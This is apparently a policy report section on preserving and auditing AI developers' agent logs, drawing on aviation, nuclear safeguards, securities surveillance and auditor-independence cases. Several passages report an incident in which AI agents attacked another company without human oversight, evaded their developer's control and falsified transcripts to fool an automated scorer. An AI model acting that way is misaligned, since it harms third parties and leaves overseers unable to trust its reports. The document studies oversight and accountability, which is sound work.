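A regulator or auditor could instead receive readable copies, either continuously or only after a serious incident. The second option is roughly how aviation treats flight recorders. The airline carries and normally controls them, but the investigator takes control of them after an accident.

In the United States, the investigator is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). *Preservation of aircraft wreckage, mail, cargo, and records*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the operator of an aircraft in a notifiable accident or incident to preserve the recordings, as far as possible, until the NTSB takes custody or releases them. The operator must also keep every internal document and memorandum about the event until the NTSB allows otherwise. Another section requires operators to keep recorder data for at least 60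 days after certain accidents that end a flight, or longer on request.

These rules still depend on the operator's staff in the first hours. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 soon after take-off from Portland. The crew landed safely, but nobody pulled the circuit breaker on the cockpit voice recorder, which kept only the latest two hours. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that the sound of the accident had been recorded over by the time investigators wanted it. The NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* recommends that airlines add the steps for saving a recording to their checklists for both crews and ground staff.

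The Federal Aviation Administration's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) raises the minimum recording length for new aircraft from two hours to 25. The National Transportation Safety Board had listed 14 events between 2003 and 2018 in which the recording was lost, and at least 14 more since. In one of them, an Air Canada crew nearly landed on a taxiway where other aircraft were waiting, and the recorder overwrote the audio before the airline's officials understood how serious the event had been. A 25-hour recorder costs at most about $5,200 more than a two-hour one.

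The hold on deletion proposed in Section 2 should likewise start automatically after a defined incident, without waiting for a manager to decide how bad it was. Brundage and colleagues recommend extra audits after serious incidents. Those audits should begin with the outside investigator copying the affected systems in full. If such a rule had applied to OpenAI, investigators could have copied the old package server's disk and any surviving messages from May and June themselves.

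Aviation rules also protect the recordings that investigators collect. According to the NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorder Handbook for Aviation Accident Investigation* (2019), all staff who learn what is on a recording are bound by nondisclosure law, and the agency can discipline anyone who releases it without permission. The U.S. Code's *Discovery and use of cockpit and surface vehicle recordings and transcripts* also limits litigants' access to cockpit transcripts that the NTSB hasn't published. Similar protection would probably make AI developers more willing to hand over transcripts, but it would also make it harder for people harmed by the agents to get evidence.

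People usually notice an air accident, but an AI incident can go undetected for months. Anthropic took about seven months to find its earliest break-in. A handover triggered by an incident can't happen until someone discovers the incident. Airlines also use a standard flight recorder that someone else designed, wired to a fixed set of microphones and sensors, whereas an AI developer's own engineers build the software that records its agents, and the evidence is spread over many machines.

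With continuous copying, the regulator doesn't have to wait for records. If the developer later refuses access, goes bankrupt or changes hands, the regulator still has everything delivered up to that day. But it also has to protect all of those records, and regulators can be hacked. In 2016 hackers broke into the SEC's filing system and stole companies' unpublished results, which traders used to make money.

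### Nuclear seals on the operator's site

Developers that don't want copies of their logs to leave their premises can look to nuclear safeguards, the checks the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to establish whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons. The operator keeps the material, but the agency's standard agreement, published in 1972, lets inspectors install their own surveillance equipment and, where the country has agreed the details, put their own seals on containers.

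A seal can be easy to break as long as tampering is easy to detect. Before the International Atomic Energy Agency uses one of its traditional metal seals, it photographs the unique marks inside. An inspector later removes the seal and sends it to headquarters in Vienna, where staff compare the marks with the photograph. Anyone can cut the wire, but it is hard to leave a convincing seal in place afterward. If the agency can't verify that nuclear material is still in peaceful use, its board can report the country to the UN Security Council.

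For AI records, the equivalent would be a server that an outsider owns, seals and administers in the developer's building. The developer's software could add transcripts but not change or remove them, and auditors would read them on site. Nothing would cross the internet, and a thief would have to get through the developer's security first.

The weakness is that the host can deny inspectors access to the records, even when they are sealed. In February 2021 Iran cut back its cooperation with the IAEA. The agency's cameras kept running at several sites, but Iran kept the recordings and said it would hand them over only if the United States lifted sanctions. That September the two sides agreed that inspectors could service the cameras and replace the storage media, which would stay in Iran under joint seals. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 of the cameras. The IAEA, which couldn't get at the sealed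 recordings, later reported that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" about how many centrifuges Iran had made.

A developer could do the same by cancelling an auditor's building pass, and it would face much less pressure than a country that breaches a treaty. If the developer went bankrupt, its landlord might remove the server when clearing the room.

Physical seals also suit uranium better than data. Inspectors can weigh uranium and compare the result with the accounts, and nobody can copy it. An auditor can't tell from a sealed server how many transcripts should have arrived. Somebody could also erase the disks over the network without breaking the seal, so the auditor would still need hashes. A container of spent fuel can sit untouched for years, but engineers use transcripts every day, so the sealed version would have to be a second copy.

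### Are outside copies worth the risk?

The main objection to outside copies is that they give thieves a second target, which is a serious problem if the copies are readable. If the developer and the outside holder each have an independent 5% chance of a theft in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is almost 10%. Transcripts don't normally contain the model's weights, so a thief couldn't run the model but could learn a good deal about how to build one.

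Encryption with a split key removes most of this extra risk, since a thief would need the files and two of the three key shares. Badly written software could still expose the records, and so could opening them. The key holders should open them only on a machine with no internet connection, and erase the machine afterwards. The developer can also submit each hash immediately but send the encrypted text a week later, after replacing any passwords and login tokens in it. If the developer deleted something during that week, the auditor would know but couldn't recover it.

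The other way to limit the damage is to send only part of the records. A developer could send the tool-call logs, identities, access logs and approvals, and keep the instructions and reasoning in-house. The outside copy would show an agent logging in to colleagues' machines at 15.40, but not whether it was looking for a missing folder or for something to steal. In the Hugging Face case, investigators with only a list of commands would have had to guess why the agents attacked.

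It is better to choose based on what the agent can do, as Section 2 recommends for retention. If an agent can reach the internet, launch training runs or change the logging software, full encrypted copies of its logs should be stored outside the developer. For a chat assistant with no tools, hashes are enough. Some developers will insist that certain material, such as details of model architecture, never leaves their premises. They can reasonably keep it on a sealed server, as long as the auditor's report states that this part of the evidence depends on the developer's continued cooperation.

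Because no single arrangement suits every purpose, a developer with powerful internal agents should combine internal audit, hashes of the logs held outside the company, and an independent custodian. It should give readable copies to an investigator only after a serious incident.

| Arrangement | Routine compliance | Incident investigation | Long-term accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | Enough for assistants without tools | Weak, because the developer chooses the evidence | Poor; bankruptcy or a new owner can end it |
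| Developer with an internal audit function | Good for frequent checks, since nothing has to leave | Useful for saving records on the first day, but not convincing alone | Weak, because it depends on the board |
| Developer with hashes lodged outside | Good and very cheap; a sensible minimum for everyone | Good if the developer cooperates | Exposes later changes but can't restore lost text |
| Independent custodian with a split key | More than most checks need, apart from test openings | Strong, even if the developer refuses access | Best of the five, if somebody has paid for the storage |
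| Regulator or auditor with readable copies | Too risky for everyday checks | Best after a serious incident, for the records involved | Survives the developer, but the danger of a leak lasts as long as the copies do |

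## Whether a central body should collect the records

The arrangements in Section 7 protect one developer's records at a time. An auditor who works at only one company can't tell whether a fault she finds there is common elsewhere. A central body with records from several developers might be able to, though how much it could learn depends on what the developers send.

| What developers send | What the body could learn that an audit of one company can't show | What it would still miss |
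|---|---|---|
| Full transcripts | Whether the same odd behaviour occurs at several companies, even if nobody recognised it at the time | Anything the companies didn't record |
| Summary statistics in a common format, such as blocked actions per million tool calls | Whether one company's rate is unusually high or low | Why the rates differ |
| Incident reports | Whether incidents at different companies have the same cause | Incidents that nobody noticed or reported |
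| Hashes and an index of what exists | Which companies hold records that bear on a suspected common fault, and which have unusual gaps | The contents of the records |

Most proposals for AI reporting concern incidents. In 2024 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, proposed a mixture of mandatory, voluntary and public reporting. The same year, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, urged the UK government to set up a reporting system. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a common format for AI incident reports in 2025. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, by the legal researchers Arnold and Llerena (2026), proposes that developers report regularly on their unreleased models and be allowed to anonymise and combine some of the reports.

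A public collection, the AI Incident Database, also exists already. But its entry for the Hugging Face attack, *Incident 1604*, relies on what OpenAI and others disclosed.

None of these proposals would have developers routinely send full transcripts of internal work to a shared store. The arguments for doing that come from other sectors, mainly aviation and finance.

### Five companies with two cases each

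Suppose five developers each run a million agent sessions in a quarter, and each finds two sessions in which an agent deleted files outside its own folder. Every company compares its two sessions on 200 details, such as the version of each software package and the type of machine. Assume that each detail is present in 10% of ordinary sessions and that the details are independent. The chance that two unrelated sessions both have a particular detail is:

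10% × 10% = 1%

Each company should therefore expect about two coincidences among the 200 details. Suppose the three details it finds in common are a file-handling package from an outside supplier and two coincidences. It can't tell which one matters, and two deletions in a million sessions may not seem worth more work.

A central body that receives all ten reports would see the same package in every one. The chance that a particular detail would appear in all ten by coincidence is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, and the chance that any of the 200 details would do so is about one in 50 million. Even if two of the deletions had another cause and the package appeared in only eight reports, the chance that any of the 200 details would match that often by coincidence would be about one in 13,000.

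This reasoning works only if the body knows how common the package is. If 95% of ordinary sessions used it, there would be about a 60% chance that ten unrelated reports all included it. The body therefore needs statistics on ordinary sessions as well as incident reports. With both, it can also calculate that the fault occurred in ten of the 500,000 sessions that used the package and in none of the other 4.5 million.

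The companies also have to describe the package the same way. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) quotes an earlier warning that regulators may be unable to link trading databases that have no "key fields" in common. A similar problem would arise if one AI developer logged a package's exact version and another logged only "latest".

Shared causes are plausible because developers use many of the same open-source packages, public tests and cloud providers. But the example is invented, and the best evidence that pooling records helps comes from aviation.

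### Pilots' reports to NASA

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power over them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others now send accounts of mistakes and near misses to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Its staff remove identifying details before adding a report to the database. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can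 usually avoid a fine or suspension, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports, and NASA says it has never exposed a reporter's identity. But people choose what to report, so the number of reports doesn't measure how common a problem is. A sudden rise in reports about one airport could mean more near misses there, or just that pilots have been talking about it.

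AI companies could let their staff report to a similar body. The engineer on call who let the invented agent continue at 15.40 could describe her mistake without telling her manager or a regulator. But keeping her anonymous would be much harder than keeping a pilot anonymous, because America has hundreds of thousands of pilots and only a handful of frontier AI developers. A description of one unusual internal tool might identify her company and even her team.

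### Airlines' pooled flight data

Aircraft sensors record data without anyone deciding what to report. Since 2007 the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) has combined this data from airlines with their crews' safety reports and the FAA's radar data. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, operates the programme. More than forty airlines take part, and together they account for about 99% of American airline flights.

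The airlines joined under agreed limits on how their data could be used. The FAA can't use the data to punish them, and a board of FAA and industry representatives oversees the studies. An airline can compare its own rate of unstable landings, for example, with the average for all airlines, but it can't look up the rate of a specific rival.

AI developers might accept a similar arrangement, but it would restrict what a regulator could do. If FAA inspectors can't see which airline has the worst rate, they can't choose to visit it first. In 2013 the US Transportation Department's inspector general criticised their limited access to ASIAS.

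Pooled data are also useless if nobody acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The FAA already had data in which investigators found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when an airliner and a helicopter near the airport were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically.

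### The Consolidated Audit Trail

American securities regulators collect far more. CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool* recounts the "flash crash" of May 2010, when share indices lost nearly $1 trillion in value within minutes and then recovered. Regulators took almost five months to publish a full explanation. In 2012 the SEC ordered the stock exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, to build the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a single database of orders and trades in American shares and options. They finished it in July 2024.

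According to the SEC, the CAT is now the only source where regulators can see individual orders across all the markets. The agency has used it in a case against an alleged $47 million front-running scheme. Front-running means trading ahead of large orders that the trader knows are coming. FINRA (2026), which oversees the organisation that operates the database, considers it essential to market oversight.

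The CAT has cost much more than the SEC expected. The plan it approved in 2016 allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the CAT received 154 trillion in 2024. The SEC had estimated annual running costs of $55.8 million, but the exchanges' first budget for 2025 was over $248 million. Cuts reduced the 2026 budget to about $156 million. Even with a budget of $248 million, each million records cost only about $1.60, so the expense came mostly from the number of records.

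Privacy was the other main dispute. The original plan would have linked trades to investors' names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Victory for liberty* calls the CAT one of the most intrusive surveillance programmes in finance. In 2020 the SEC let the exchanges stop collecting social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. In 2025 it let them stop collecting Americans' names, addresses and years of birth, and in January 2026 it allowed them to delete the personal details they already held. Regulators who need an investor's identity now use other sources, including an older system for requesting records from brokers, and the SEC could have designed the CAT this way from the start.

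The legal position is unsettled. Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025) reports that in July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's 2023 funding scheme as arbitrary but left the database intact. The court's main objection was that the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their costs on to brokers, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. The SEC then approved a two-year arrangement that splits the charge for each trade three ways between the exchange and the brokers. By May 2026 a brokers' association and the trading firm Citadel Securities had brought another challenge in the same court, as SIFMA's *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2026) shows.

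On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the CAT and pay for it with money from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would report much the same data as they do now, but directly to the SEC or a contractor. According to the National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*, the SEC concluded that the system is necessary but that its 29 owners have made it difficult to run. The public can comment until 25 January 2027. Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of consolidated audit trail* had reported in August that any change was unlikely before late 2027.

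The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) shows that a central body can collect an enormous number of records and find wrongdoing in them. It is weaker evidence that the same approach would work for AI, because a trade's price, quantity and time fit into standard fields, whereas a transcript may contain thousands of pages of code and reasoning.

### What developers already have to report

Incident-reporting laws already send a few facts about internal deployment to governments. Under California's SB 53, developers of the largest models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of incident:

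- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or the alteration or theft of them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

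A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, helping with weapons of mass destruction, or evading control.

Under the first category, a company wouldn't have to report the theft of its most dangerous model's weights unless the theft led to someone's death or injury. Amendments made shortly before the law passed limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

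An incident report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. The law allows the state to pass incident reports to the federal government, but does not give the same permission for the summaries of internal-use risks that developers also submit. Both the reports and the summaries are exempt from public-records requests. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly anonymised report on the incidents it has reviewed.

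The EU's definition is broader. Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes any of the following:

- death or serious harm to health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities, while providers of the most capable general-purpose models report to the European Commission's AI Office under Article 55. Companies that sign the voluntary Code of Practice for these models commit to filing a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying its own weights out of the company.

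### Whether SB 53 covered the Hugging Face attack

Others agree with Goyal and colleagues that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* gives the same conclusion, citing Politico. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". His office receives the reports, but the state's attorney general enforces the law and has announced his own investigation of the attack.

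Nobody died or was injured, and there is no sign of a billion dollars' worth of damage, so only the deception category could apply. In July, Arnold and Llerena concluded that it was "far from clear" whether the attack met all the conditions:

1. **Deception against the developer.** In July they didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The falsified transcripts that METR reported in August make this condition much easier to meet. OpenAI could reply that the agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer, not the company.
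2. **No test designed to elicit the behaviour.** Goyal and colleagues and Mission Local both describe the law as covering only incidents outside an evaluation, but the exemption is narrower than that. ExploitGym tested whether agents could hack a program, and OpenAI did not design it to make them deceive the company or attack anyone else.
3. **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest condition to satisfy, because the actual damage was so far from mass injury or a billion-dollar loss. On the other hand, the agents attacked another company without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, and the law lists both kinds of conduct.

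Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether OpenAI had a duty to report the attack. State officials did not consider it reportable on 10 August, 16 days before METR published the evidence of falsified transcripts. Even if the duty had applied, OpenAI could have met it with a few sentences, much less than it disclosed voluntarily. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law.

The attack fits the wording of the EU's Code of Practice much better. But the EU's duties apply to models on the European market, and most of the agents ran on an unreleased model.

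Arnold and Llerena criticise laws that make reporting depend on deception or loss of control, because officials often need a report to find out whether either occurred. They suggest requiring developers to report whatever would most change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as an unexpected ability to hack or a failed safeguard. New York and Illinois use the same definition as California, so all three states could miss the same incidents.

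### How strong the case for pooling is

Developers could warn each other about common faults without a central body. In 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. This is useful for faults a company has recognised and is willing to share, but in the invented example no company could recognise the pattern from its own two cases.

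A central body could also publish each company's rate of incidents, but the rates would be misleading if some companies' monitors caught a larger share of incidents than others. Suppose two companies each have 100 unauthorised logins per million sessions. One company's monitor catches 90 of them, and the other's catches 30. The company with the worse monitor would look three times safer. Companies would need to test their monitors with the planted events described in Section 5, so that the body could correct the rates for incidents the monitors miss.

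Preserving evidence is a weaker reason for a central body, because an independent custodian for each company could protect the evidence just as well. A central body could also lose its funding, as a government-run one would if Congress stopped paying for it. Five custodians with separate prepaid contracts are unlikely to all close at once.

### Objections to a central store

A central store of everyone's records would attract thieves. If five custodians each hold one company's records and each has a 5% chance of a theft in a given year, thieves will take one company's records about every four years on average. If one body holds all five companies' records at the same 5% risk, a theft will happen about once in twenty years, but the thief will get everything. The average loss is the same at equal risk, but a collection five times as large will attract more capable thieves. The best way to address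 this is to send the body less. Statistics and short incident reports would reveal some secrets, but not the source code and credentials that full transcripts contain.

Government access also creates a privacy risk, because transcripts contain employees' private messages and officials could search them for reasons unrelated to AI safety. The SEC's proposed rule for the CAT would let only authorised staff use the data, and only for regulatory purposes, but a later administration could change the rule. It would be safer to leave names out of the central records and have a nonprofit hold those records, as MITRE does for the airlines. Leaving out the names matters more, because a nonprofit can still receive a subpoena.

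Companies might also record less if they know outsiders will read the records. Engineers could discuss a problem by phone and leave it out of the ticket, or a manager could turn off an optional log. Arnold and Llerena warn of a related danger, that a company will skip risk assessments if only the assessments create a duty to report. They would set minimum requirements for every company. ASRS addresses reluctance to report by protecting people who report honest mistakes, and Kierans and colleagues suggest capping the legal liability of certified AI developers. Both ideas come from other sectors, and nobody has tested them on AI developers. Any protection should exclude deliberate deletion, or a company could destroy its logs, report the loss and escape the consequences.

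Cost is a serious objection only to collecting full transcripts. By the estimates in Section 2, five developers with 30,000 agents each would produce about 950 terabytes of text a year, which is cheap to store. But at the price in Section 5, having an AI model read it all once would cost about $475 million, nearly twice the CAT's highest budget. Handling incident reports and monthly statistics would take perhaps a few dozen staff.

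National rivalry limits what any central body can collect. American developers won't send their secrets to a body that Chinese officials can search, and Chinese developers will feel the same about an American one. An American body would therefore miss faults that appear only in Chinese models. Allies could still share some findings. Arnold and Llerena point out that the AI Act lets European regulators exchange confidential information with other countries that have signed suitable agreements. Rivals could at least exchange warnings about a faulty software package, since a warning need only include the package's name, its version and a description of the fault.

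On this evidence, a central body should start by collecting incident reports, common statistics and an index with hashes, and leave the transcripts with each developer and its custodian. When several reports point to the same cause, the body should be able to demand every company's relevant transcripts from a particular period. In the file-deletion example, it could ask for all sessions that used the suspect package, including those in which nothing went wrong. It should also have a deadline for warning the companies, and publish how long each company takes to respond.

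## Conflicts of interest when the developer controls the evidence

Even if a central body collects incident reports, each developer still decides what to look for and what to send. A harsh audit can delay a product, help a plaintiff or bring in a regulator, so the developer would rather have a mild one. It can get one without lying, because at least six of its decisions affect what an auditor finds and what the public hears, and each can have an ordinary business reason.

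| Decision | How a developer can tilt the audit without a false statement | Check |
|---|---|---|
| What to log | Leave a route to a model unrecorded because engineers don't need it for debugging | The auditor plants test events on routes she chooses |
| What to keep | Set a short deletion period and follow it | A minimum retention period, and a hold that starts automatically after an incident |
| What to select | Hand over the transcripts that match its own search terms | The auditor draws a sample from the complete list of sessions |
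| Whom to invite | Pass over an evaluator who wrote a harsh report last time | Somebody else assigns the evaluator, for a fixed term |
| Whom to pay | Give more work to evaluators it likes | A common fund pays a flat fee, and the evaluator does no other business with the developer |
| What to redact | Remove accurate but damaging evidence as commercially sensitive | A regulator gets the full text and can ask a second expert to review it |

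If six successive decisions each keep a fifth of the remaining unfavourable evidence from the public, only about 26% of the original evidence (0.8⁶) gets through. An employee who made just one of those decisions might honestly believe that the company had hidden nothing important.

The best evidence on choosing and paying auditors comes from factories in western India.

### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

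The state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Traditionally, the plants chose and paid the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed this for some plants. According to 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes, the sample was 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, of which 233 entered the new system and 240 kept the old one.

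The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, set in advance and high enough to cover the cost of real measurements plus a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency made back-checks, returning to a random sample of plants to repeat the auditor's readings.
- In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

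Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), while back-checks put the true figure at 59%. The reported readings clustered just below the limit. Some auditors had taken no readings.

Under the new system, the share of readings that auditors falsely reported as compliant fell by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems were more honest at the plants the researchers had assigned to them, which suggests that the main problem was their incentives.

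The plants also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations. If readings across plants followed a bell curve, a cut of that size would move a plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The worst polluters made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator saved its heaviest penalties for them. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each change contributed. With random assignment but no back-checks, for example, auditors might have had no particular reason to favour the plant and still done no work.

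### What would work for AI

A central pool and a flat fee would be easy to adopt for AI auditing. Developers could pay into a fund in proportion to their computing power, and the fund could pay auditors whether or not the developer liked their last report.

Auditors can be assigned at random only if they are interchangeable. Measuring dust in a chimney is a standard job, but the four organisations that OpenAI engaged in November 2026 have different specialities. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research will study whether models covertly work against their developers, while Goodfire will analyse models during training. Swapping the two at random would waste their expertise. Random assignment could start with testing whether a log is complete, which many more firms could do because it resembles ordinary security and accounting work.

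Back-checks are the hardest part to copy, because they require a quantity that someone else can measure independently. The technical agency in Gujarat could measure the same chimney with its own instrument. Some facts about deployment records can also be checked independently. A second auditor can trace another 100 network events to their transcripts, or count the planted test events that reached the log. If she gets a very different result, someone has made a mistake or acted dishonestly.

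The second auditor must collect her own evidence, because if the developer gives both auditors the same selected transcripts, they will agree with each other and may both be wrong. A second team could measure the smoke from a plant in Gujarat because the plant kept emitting it. An AI agent's attack happens once, so nobody can examine it again if the developer has deleted the transcripts.

No instrument can measure whether a monitor is good enough, or how likely a model is to escape control next year. A second expert could still review the first one's reasoning, but a disagreement between them wouldn't show that either had been dishonest. Paying auditors a bonus for accuracy on such questions would therefore be a bad idea, because they might learn to give whatever answer the reviewer was likely to agree with.

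Where back-checks are possible, a simple calculation shows how many an audit system needs. Suppose an auditor who softens a finding keeps a contract worth $2 million, but loses a licence worth $10 million if someone catches her. If *p* is the chance of being caught, softening pays when:

2 × (1 − *p*) > 10 × *p*

This is true whenever *p* is below 1/6, or about 17%. If back-checks catch only half of the softened findings, the system has to recheck at least a third of all reports to deter an auditor who cares only about money. Smaller penalties would require more checks.

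Honest reports also have to lead to action. The plants in Gujarat cut their pollution because a regulator could punish them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

### Andersen and Enron

An outside auditor can also destroy evidence. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. The total was about half a percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue of more than $9 billion, but Enron was one of the most important clients of the Houston office that did the work.

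In October 2001, as Enron's accounting problems emerged, a lawyer at its auditor, Arthur Andersen, reminded the Houston team of the firm's document policy, which called for staff to discard drafts and notes they no longer needed. Staff shredded paper and deleted emails for weeks, and stopped in November after the SEC sent a subpoena.

A jury convicted Arthur Andersen of obstructing the SEC in 2002. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, after the firm had collapsed, because the judge's instructions had let jurors convict without finding that Andersen knew it was doing wrong. The case shows how a routine deletion policy can be used to destroy evidence, and how hard it is to prove afterwards why people followed the policy when they did.

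Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Its main rules on records and auditors are:

- Anyone who destroys records in order to obstruct a federal investigation, including one that hasn't started, can face up to 20 years in prison.
- Auditors have to keep their working papers. The SEC set the period at seven years.
- An auditor can't sell certain other services, such as bookkeeping or the design of financial systems, to a public company it audits.
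- A committee of independent directors hires, pays and oversees the auditor.
- The partner in charge of an audit has to hand over to someone else after five years.
- A new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspects auditors' work. Public companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory fee.

American companies still choose and pay their auditors, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, but inspectors now review a sample of the audits. In 2023, inspectors reported serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed, though they choose many of those audits because the audits look risky.

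The rule on destroying records already covers AI transcripts if a prosecutor can prove intent. It may soon matter, because California sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI now has a legal duty to preserve records relevant to the suit, but it also has more reason to worry about what an auditor might write down. AI auditors should have to keep their working papers too, stored where neither they nor the developer can delete them unnoticed.

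### Boeing's delegated certification

Regulators sometimes let a company's own staff check its work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long delegated much of aircraft certification to the manufacturers' employees. At Boeing, these employees acted for the FAA when they approved a design, but Boeing paid them and managed their careers. The FAA has good reasons to delegate, since it could never hire enough engineers to check every part, and the manufacturer's staff know the aircraft best.

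Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed each plane's nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that some Boeing employees authorized to do certification work for the FAA knew about safety problems and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees in this role, 39% of respondents said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

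In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing also admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about how MCAS worked. Better-protected delegates might not have stopped the two pilots, but they would have given the FAA another chance to learn the truth.

A law passed in December 2020 kept the system of delegation. It requires the FAA to approve each employee who acts for it, gives those employees FAA advisers, and prohibits the company from interfering with their work.

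AI developers have a similar arrangement when their own staff collect the data for an outside assessment, as two Anthropic researchers did for METR's report in November. The auditor may have no alternative, because outsiders don't know the developer's systems. But she should state which tasks employees did, repeat a few of them herself, and give those employees a way to contact her without going through a manager.

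### Unpaid evaluators who need another invitation

METR doesn't take payment from developers for its assessments. It used free credits in the Hugging Face investigation, but these are a much weaker temptation than a fee because it needed them to analyse the transcripts. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, describes similar terms for a six-week project that begins in December. OpenAI will pay for computing, devices and office space, but Transluce and its staff take no payment.

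Even an unpaid evaluator needs access, because without it she has nothing to publish and little to show her donors. METR admits that its wish to keep developers inviting outsiders, mentioned in Section 6, influenced both how it drafted its Hugging Face report and how it handled redactions. It also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI gave feedback that went beyond redactions.

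Nothing in the report suggests that METR hid a finding to please OpenAI. METR also had a public-spirited reason to be careful, because a report that scared off every other developer could leave the public knowing less in the long run. But emphasis and tone affect what readers and journalists remember, and no back-check can measure them. METR deserves credit for disclosing this conflict of interest, which other evaluators who depend on developers' invitations presumably face too, whether or not they mention it.

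A fixed term for the investigator would help more than a ban on fees. If METR had the right to investigate every serious incident at OpenAI for the next three years, it could write a harsh report in the first year without losing the second investigation. METR would still have to think about renewal, unless someone other than OpenAI decided whether to renew the term.

In the Transluce project, OpenAI approves the individual staff members, can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, and decides whether to grant requests for further access. Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but can't publish results about such models, so the public won't learn from this project how they behaved. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings and could act on them.

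Personal ties can matter as much as money. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but that answers only part of the criticism. The field is so small that most qualified people have friends or former colleagues at a developer, and banning all such ties would leave almost nobody to do the audits. Disclosure and waiting periods are more realistic. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes both in its protocols for outside assessors.

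### Anthropic and Accenture

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards as an embedded evaluator. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

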